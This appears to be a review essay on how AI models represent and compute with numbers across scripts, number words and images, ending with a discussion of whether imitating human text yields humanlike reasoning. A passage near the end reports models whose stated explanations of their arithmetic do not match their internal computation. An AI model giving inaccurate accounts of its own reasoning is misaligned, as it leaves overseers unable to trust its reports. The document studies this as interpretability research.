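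### Arithmetic in rare scripts

Scientific notation changes how a number is built, but most of the scripts in *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) change only the shapes of the digits. The title, for example, repeats 1,729 in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The researchers wrote 336 arithmetic problems in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts, including Thai, Tamil and Osmanya, a rare script for Somali. For most of these scripts, a model with one representation per number would only need to link each new symbol to the representation it already has.

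The four large models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, named the script correctly 94 to 96 percent of the time and converted numbers to ordinary digits correctly 77 to 92 percent of the time. But their accuracy fell by an average of 66 to 87 percent when they had to calculate in the other scripts.

The models' difficulty with arithmetic in unfamiliar digits may not mean that they lack a notation-independent representation of number to calculate with, since people would struggle too. An English speaker who had just learned the Devanagari digits could easily read a number aloud, but might fail to multiply two numbers mentally and give the answer in Devanagari, despite having a concept of number. The models faced similar demands. The prompts asked for only the answer, in the same script as the question, so the models had to interpret the digits, calculate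 and convert the result back without writing anything down.

A second experiment suggests that writing the answer was part of the difficulty. Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits but changed the punctuation, for instance from 922,436.38 to 922.436,38, the usual form in much of Europe. Most of the models did fairly well when they could answer in any format and worse when they had to copy the format of the question. The team did not run the equivalent test for scripts, in which the models could have answered in ordinary digits.

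Accuracy also depended on the surrounding words. In the main test, an English phrase such as "divided by" stood between the two numbers. When the team translated this phrase into a language that uses the digits' script, accuracy rose substantially, although the digits stayed the same. The co-occurrence explanation fits this result better than a common number code does, since Hindi digits usually appear among Hindi words. If a model converted the digits into a common code before calculating, the language of the operator should make little difference. The team suspects a similar cause for the poor results with 922.436,38, because groups of digits separated by full stops in the training text often come from internet addresses rather than arithmetic.

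Prompts helped most when they included a key listing each unfamiliar digit beside its ordinary equivalent. Reddy and colleagues say that such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but their regression analysis, which left out Gemini and five of the scripts, suggests a smaller effect. By its estimates, the prompt with the key multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.8, while writing the numbers in Devanagari divided the odds by about 7 and writing them in Chinese by about 35. The Chinese numbers were also harder because they used characters for hundreds, thousands and ten thousands instead of a plain row of digits.

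Rarity explains only some of these differences. In samples from four large text collections, Devanagari digits were 13 times as common as Khmer digits, but the two scripts reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The number of tokens also matters, since models did worse on scripts whose digits the tokenizer splits into several tokens each. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from reading the input, before any number code could be involved.

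A key could help a model connect new symbols to a common number code, or it could help the model rewrite the problem in ordinary digits, so the benefit alone doesn't show which is happening. Probes could distinguish the two. If a probe trained on ordinary digits worked on Devanagari digits in the middle layers and failed only near the output, the number would be present and the difficulty would be in expressing it.

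### Invented number names

The models in the script experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and a related test found rapid progress since then. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six languages of number names and gave models a few dozen examples from each, including the names for 1 to 30, the tens and a few larger numbers. The models then had to write the names of 500 other numbers, up to 999,999. One language put the units before the tens, like "four and twenty" in older English. Another used "one thousand" for 1,000 but "thousand two" for 2,000, an order that occurs in some West African languages.

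Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also in the script experiment, failed badly on three of the six languages when it reasoned its way to the answers. When it wrote a program to produce the names, almost none of them were completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no mistakes in four languages. Its apparent mistakes in the other two exposed a bug in Li and Sproat's own program, which treated every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163, as the number one. Opus had inferred the more natural rule, and Li and Sproat conclude that it effectively solved the task.

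These words were invented, so the model could not have learned from its training text which digits they match. However models come to link "5" to "five", a strong model can evidently set up a new notation within a single prompt, so it is risky to assume that late-2026 models still fail at arithmetic in rare scripts. But rules about position are enough for this task, as they were for spelling out 42017, so it does not test whether the model understands quantity. Asking Opus which of two invented names stood for the larger number, or asking for a number roughly halfway between them, would have come closer to testing that.

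### One count, several ways of writing it

The choice of notation for an answer can also show whether a model determines the number before it produces the symbols. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of letters separated by commas. Every model whose limit they could establish eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items. This included newer models such as Claude Fable 5, which counted reliably up to 317 items.

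Dai and Fan could compare answer formats in seven cases. They asked for the count in digits, in English words, as four digits separated by spaces, or as the last digit alone. Changing the format did not consistently raise or lower the point at which models lost count. For the median model, that point was the same with words as with digits.

Gemma 4 26B's most common error was to answer exactly ten too low, in both digits and words. It answered immediately, so the error could not have come from written working. An error of the same size in both notations probably arises before the model chooses how to write the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were often exactly 100 too low in digits, words and spaced digits, but it reasoned at length first and could have made the error then.

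This is some evidence for a count independent of the output notation, but the count doesn't resemble an analog magnitude. Errors of exactly 10 or 100 look like mistakes in one digit, as in the sums that Levy and Geva studied. When Gemini had to give only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, including many beyond the point where its full counts failed.

Counting depended more on the notation of the input. A counter that simply added one for each item should work equally well for any symbol, but Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters separated by commas and only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models, differences between the models explained 77 percent of the variation in counting limits, and the choice of symbols explained 6 percent. The effect of the symbols is therefore usually modest, though it can be very large for a particular model and symbol.

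### Number in vision networks

Unlike these notations, a picture of scattered dots shows a quantity without symbols. A vision network can pick up some information about that quantity without learning from text or from any task about number. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, before and after it learned to classify photographs. Even with random weights, it had units that responded most to particular numbers of dots. A classifier trained on one of its layers could pick the larger of two sets 84.5 percent of the time before AlexNet's training and 85.4 percent afterward.

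If random weights are nearly enough for a probe to find the number of dots in a model's hidden states, the probe's success reveals little about what the model has learned. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to earlier work on simple dot pictures, where probes could exceed 99 percent accuracy before the model had processed the image.

Training helped networks separate number from other quantities. Cho and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of two pictures of two-coloured sets of dots had the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. The classifier was right 49.9 percent of the time with the untrained AlexNet, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6 percent with the trained one. Training widened the angle between the directions for number and for proportion in all 12 networks they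 examined.

The team then changed this angle artificially. Widening it barely affected how accurately a classifier could read either quantity, but made its reading of one depend less on the directions that encoded the other. A quantity can therefore be easy to decode and still be entangled with something else. These results are about classifiers that the team attached because the networks had no number task of their own.

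The usual marks of a magnitude code also appear in such networks. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained the ResNet-50 network to classify photographs and tested it regularly during training on pictures of one to nine items. Distance and ratio effects emerged early and grew stronger, while the size effect stayed weak. Like Shah and colleagues, they used the similarity of internal states as a stand-in for human response times, so the same reservation applies. The effects were also weak for the most varied pictures, which included clip art. Still, without training on any human writing, a network can acquire some of the patterns that psychologists link to the human number line.

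### From dots to digits

A model with these patterns for dots may still lack any connection between three dots and the digit 3. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested for this connection in 46 vision models, using pictures of dots, raised fingers, computer-drawn spheres and handwritten digits. For each kind of picture, they found the direction in which a model's representation moves when 2 becomes 3, then checked whether it matched the direction for the same change in another kind.

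The models always had a consistent direction within one kind of picture, but the match between kinds was better than chance in only 46.9 percent of cases. The table shows average cosine similarities for five of the models, and a dash means the match was no better than chance.

| Model | Learned from | Dots to spheres | Dots to digits | Digits to dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Images with category labels | 0.05 | – | 0.03 |
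| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.12 | – | – |
| MAE | Images alone | 0.30 | – | – |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The two models that learned from images alone had some connection between dots and spheres, which are both sets of objects, but none between dots and handwritten digits. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, connected all four kinds of picture. Language probably links a digit to a set, because captions use "three" for both. If so, the link resembles second-order co-occurrence, with the caption as the common neighbour. Five models aren't enough to establish this, and they also differ in other ways.

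Even in CLIP and SigLIP, the links between dots and digits are weak, whereas similarities within each kind of picture ranged from 0.51 to 0.86. The test also covers only the step from 2 to 3, so it cannot distinguish magnitude from identity. A direction that means "labelled three, not two" would pass. If the direction represented an increase in quantity, it should also partly match the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5.

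Sonthalia and colleagues also tested transfer between sets and digits directly, by using the direction from one kind of picture to classify another. This worked better in models whose directions matched more closely. Eger and colleagues found transfer in people only from digits to dots, whereas the directions in CLIP and SigLIP matched both ways. The two measures are too different to show that the models have a more unified code than people do.

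### Naming the number of things in a picture

A vision-language model asked how many things are in a picture has to turn a set into a numeral. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested seven such models on 10,800 artificial pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies, people or dots. They controlled the size and spacing of the items so that models could not answer by judging how much of the picture was full. The models chose from 12 answers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Overall accuracy ranged from 16 percent for InternVL3-1B to 84 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

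The four best models were right 95 percent of the time for one to four items, 86 percent for five to 20, and 52 percent for larger sets. People are also nearly perfect up to about four items when they have no time to count. But beyond that range, the models' errors don't follow the human pattern. Most of the larger options differed by a similar ratio, so a system with a constant Weber fraction should distinguish 46 from 74 about as well as 11 from 18. The models' average relative error instead rose from 4 percent for medium sets to about 17 percent for large ones, and they underestimated sets of more than 50. This looks more like counting that fails on large sets than like an approximate sense of quantity.

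Fu, Li and colleagues also gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100. In the four models that counted best, the main direction of variation closely followed a logarithmic scale, and in the others it usually did not. But the best models were also mostly larger and newer, and the team describes its internal evidence as correlational. The team did not test whether the direction found for digits also placed sets of dots in order, as a shared magnitude code would require.

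Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model from scratch to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones in pictures of a Go board only up to 49. If the model had a single code for quantity, it should have been able to use the numerals from 50 to 99 to count stones in the pictures too.

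It could not do this. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell immediately from 100 percent to zero, although it still counted text perfectly up to 99. The model still held the information about the stones, since a probe trained on boards with up to 49 stones could identify the individual stones on fuller boards and recover their total. The model could also often judge whether a board and a list of characters had the same number of items. Its accuracy on these judgements was above 70 percent in the lower part of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

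The model could therefore often match 75 stones to 75 characters, and 75 characters to "75", but not 75 stones to "75". If it had a single representation of 75, it should have managed the third match too. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model had separate codes for visual and written quantities, though its success at matching boards to lists suggests that the separation was incomplete. A simpler explanation for the sudden failure at 50 is that the model may have learned not to give answers above 49, because no counting question about a picture had one during training. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B also had most trouble turning a quantity into a numeral, but the team tested it only up to 20 stones.

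### A causal test across dots, digits and words

No published study appears to have shown that a model uses one number feature for dots, digits and number words. Most of the methods for testing this already exist, and the closest experiments transfer a count between two pictures. Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They copied hidden states from the run on five dots into the run on three and checked whether the model answered "five".

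Replacing the states for the picture worked before about layer 15. In later layers, replacing the state of the prompt's last token became more effective, with the largest effect at layer 23. Between layers 15 and 22, the count evidently moves from the picture to the last token, where the model produces its answer. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar two-stage pattern in several models, though the layer where the shift happens varies.

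To test for a common code, researchers could copy the hidden state for "seven" from a run on a sentence into a run on a picture of five dots. A late edit might change only the word that the model is about to output. Dai and Fan found that the part of the hidden state that carries the answer to a counting question also carries the answer when a model simply copies a number. Researchers would therefore have to choose the layers carefully and avoid questions that ask for the number itself. If the model then answered that the picture had more than six dots, and chose nine as the total after someone added two, the copied state would be working as a number in more than one task.

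Such a result could still come from a shared label for seven. To help separate labels from magnitudes, researchers could set the feature halfway between its values for 4 and 16 and ask the model for an estimate.

| What dots, digits and words share | Result of copying "seven" into a picture of five dots | Result of setting the feature halfway between 4 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No number code | No consistent change | No consistent change |
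| Labels only | Model treats the set as seven | Answers near 4 or 16, or unrelated errors |
| An evenly spaced magnitude scale | Model treats the set as about seven | Answers near 10 |
| A logarithmic magnitude scale | Model treats the set as about seven | Answers near 8 |

The researchers should find the feature using only one notation, to avoid repeating the mistake made with the joint probe. They should also compare the effect of editing the feature with the effect of random edits of the same size, and check that the model still correctly reports other details of the picture, such as colour.

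Another approach is to teach a model a new symbol through pictures alone, as Studdiford and Misra (2026) did for grammatical number in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*. They showed two small vision-language models pictures of an invented creature, with one new word for a single creature and another for several. The accompanying sentences were otherwise identical, and training changed only the embeddings of the two new words. In later sentences without pictures, the models preferred "jumps" after the singular and "jump" after the plural more often than chance. Editing the models' existing grammar mechanisms affected the new words much as it affected familiar nouns.

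Grammar requires only a distinction between one and more than one. To test quantity, researchers could pair a new symbol with pictures of seven scattered dots, then ask in text whether the symbol is larger than five or what it equals when added to two. The model might pass by silently naming the dots "seven" and treating the new symbol as a synonym. Using sets that the model can compare but cannot name, like the boards with more than 49 stones, would make this shortcut much harder.

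## What number features imply about humanlike reasoning from imitating text

A model that used one number code for dots, digits and words might still calculate very differently from people. This matters for the broader hope that a language model trained to imitate human writing will come to reason as the writers do. A model that reasoned like people would be easier to understand, and perhaps to trust, because people know a good deal about how other people think and where they go wrong.

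Shared number features alone don't show that imitating text leads to humanlike reasoning. A model that represents "5" and "five" alike would also need to have something like the human concept of five, calculate with it as people do, and reason like people about matters other than arithmetic.

### Imitation and prediction

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building AI that reproduces the steps of human thought, so that it would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons people do. Conjecture does not aim to reproduce neurons, and it accepts any underlying mechanism as long as the description in terms of human steps holds and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. The company expects such systems to stay within the human range of abilities and to fail in familiar ways.

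The proposal does not assume that ordinary language models already work like this. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that succeeds without anyone knowing how, and it puts most modern machine learning in that category. On its website, it recommends building AI from components and using language models sparingly. In this view, engineers have to build humanlike reasoning because training on human text does not supply it.

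Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as people do. An actress who plays an error-prone person has to work out which errors that person would make, but she need not be error-prone herself. Similarly, someone can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without working like a handaxe. Much text is also harder to predict than to write. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse that a model has to predict token by token, with a fixed number of layers for each token.

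Several readers disputed the word "harder". One reply to Yudkowsky points out that human brains also try to minimise errors in predicting sensory input. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was arguing against a narrower belief, that a model imitating human text can't gain abilities that humans lack. The post rebuts that belief well, but it gives less support to the conclusion about how models think, because a task can reward superhuman skill without ruling out humanlike methods.

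*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models to brains, which, according to the theory of predictive coding, learn by constantly predicting the next sensory input. This is a close but inexact analogue of predicting the next token, so brains and models might have something in common as predictors. But a brain that learns to predict tigers doesn't start to think like a tiger, so the comparison gives no reason to expect that predicting people makes a model think like them. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) argues more generally that a system can predict a process well without resembling it inside. Such a system could still resemble the process, and only evidence from inside the models can settle whether they do.

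None of these works discusses number features, so applying the evidence about numbers to them is an inference. Arithmetic is still a useful test case because schools teach explicit procedures for it and people have written those procedures down many times.

### From a shared code to a shared procedure

A feature that responds to a number in many notations may encode only its last digit, so it is uncertain evidence that the model has a concept of that number. Even a clearly humanlike representation would not show how the model calculates.

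Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, much as a person might picture the year, but doesn't use the circle to calculate. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by Goodfire, the company behind it, gives the example of finding the month six months after August. A person could look across the circle to February, but Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

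To show this, the team copied part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model usually printed 14, sometimes 114, and never a month, although 14 and 2 would have been the same place if Llama had moved around the circle. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, produced February about as reliably as Llama normally answers such questions. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

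Numbering the months is not especially alien, since plenty of people would add 8 and 6 and subtract 12. The way Llama gets to 14 is stranger. Clusters of neurons work out the remainders of the sum in parallel:

(6 + 8) mod 2 = 0, (6 + 8) mod 5 = 4, (6 + 8) mod 10 = 4.

These remainders fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model also needs some information about size to choose between them.

A model can also use the same procedure across several formats without it being one that humans use. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examined problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format, such as code or a word problem, but got wrong as symbolic expressions. The team copied the activity of neurons common to all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions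 and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

These neurons implement what earlier researchers called a "bag of heuristics". One might respond when the result falls in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and another when its digits fit a pattern. The three most common kinds responded to the result, not to the numbers being added, so copying them may have supplied a finished answer instead of correcting the calculation. Researchers disagree about whether heuristics fully explain how models do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that other studies have found more orderly mechanisms that handle a sum digit by digit.

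Agreement between models doesn't show that they use the same procedure either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to a core group of 14 models. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the models' hidden states was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing the input but not strategies for reasoning.

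That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support, because two models could follow the same steps and still have dissimilar hidden states. The high early similarity is also less meaningful than it looks, since networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Mathematics was a partial exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on problems that most models solved and 0.76 on those that most failed. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods work in arithmetic, so successful models have to use similar ones. This might also bring models closer to people, but the study compared models only with each other.

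### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison with human arithmetic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for it that is easier to interpret, with 30 million features in place of the neurons, and traced which features led to a given answer. For several tasks, they then altered features in the real model to check the result.

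For 36 + 59, the trace split into two main paths. One combined features for numbers of roughly the right size to give a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

In idealised form, the model picks the number with the right last digit that lies closest to its rough estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so this works whenever

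|rough estimate − true sum| < 5.

An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the model picks 95. It doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already includes it.

Parts of how Claude adds resemble human mental arithmetic. As Lindsey and colleagues note, many people have also memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. People can also estimate a sum as well as calculate it, and in Dehaene's model they use different codes for remembered facts and for approximate size. The rough path is some evidence that Claude uses approximate magnitude to calculate, which probes alone could not show.

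A child who learns column addition adds the units, carries the 1 and then adds the tens, whereas Claude's two paths run in parallel. The rough path also seems to involve a kind of lookup, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. People may sometimes combine an estimate with a last digit in the same way, but they don't learn to do this at school.

Tracing how a model computes single sums is slow, and its errors could provide a broader test. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* recommends studying which errors models make, because cognitive psychologists have long used errors to learn how a system works. The two methods of addition should produce different errors.

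| Sum | Forgotten carry | Rough estimate more than 5 too low | Rough estimate more than 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 31 + 52 = 83 | No carry to forget | 73 | 93 |

An answer of 85 fits both methods, so Levy and Geva's finding that Llama's wrong sums are mostly off by a multiple of 10 or 100 doesn't favor either one. Answers that are ten too high, or mistakes in sums without a carry, would be evidence for the rough estimate.

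The last-digit feature had many uses. In a list of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45, because the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

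Claude evidently uses a general procedure here rather than a memorised answer to one sum. But all these examples use digits, so they don't show that the same feature adds "thirty-six" and "fifty-nine". Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes.

### The explanation and the calculation

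When the team asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But a trace of the answer in that conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to do arithmetic because training strengthens whatever internal steps lead to the right answer. Imitation therefore gave Claude a human description of addition without the human method, which is direct evidence against inferring one from the other.

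People also misdescribe their own thinking. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head and reports carrying the 1 could be wrong too. So the mismatch alone doesn't make Claude unlike a person. But a person who adds on paper writes down the carried 1, where anyone can check it.

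The experiment didn't test what happens when a model writes out its steps, because Claude had to answer in one word. If Claude had first worked through the columns in writing, the written digits would have become part of its input, and it might have relied on them much as a person does. Even then, the written steps might not match the model's actual calculation. One model that Barman and colleagues tested wrote steps that led to a wrong sum, then gave the correct one.

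Researchers are now trying to train models to give more accurate explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its internal mechanisms, and whether it can do so better than a different model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that trained models' explanations kept up with changes in their behaviour, even though the explanations used in training stayed the same. This result is encouraging, but it concerns behaviour, and a model could correctly predict that it will answer "95" without being able to describe the two paths that produce that answer.

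### Readable but not humanlike

Reusing the same features can make a model easier to understand, even if the model does something with them that no person would. Goodfire accepts that representing a number as a group of circles probably seems alien, but Feucht and colleagues used probes trained on ordinary sums to control answers about months. For "four months after March", changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such edits generally shifted the answer as intended. The researchers had to make the features ten times as strong as normal, which is why Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

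The same tools can locate a mistake. Llama often fails when the answer runs past the end of the year, as with "twenty months after October". When the team copied the hidden states from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 percent of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn 30 into June. This method requires the model to represent numbers the same way across tasks, but that representation doesn't have to resemble a human one. A feature shared by "5" and "five" could similarly let researchers use one probe to track a number across several notations.

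A humanlike system would not automatically be readable, either. Conjecture counts much of human intuition as Magic. In the discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader objected that people are hard to interpret, persuade and align with one another. Another replied that engineers could at least inspect and edit every connection in an artificial system, which nobody can do with a brain. That advantage comes from access to the system, which engineers also have with an ordinary language model.

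Trust depends on much more than arithmetic, since an honest accountant and an embezzler can add a column of figures the same way. Conjecture expects that engineers can largely separate emotions, values and desires from humanlike thinking. If so, even a complete match between a model's arithmetic and a person's would be almost no evidence about the model's goals. The company wants systems that are as safe as humans, for the same reasons humans are, and a reader asked whether that requires knowing what those reasons are. They can't be found by studying number features. Researchers would have to study what a model computes when it decides whether to deceive someone or whose interests to put first.
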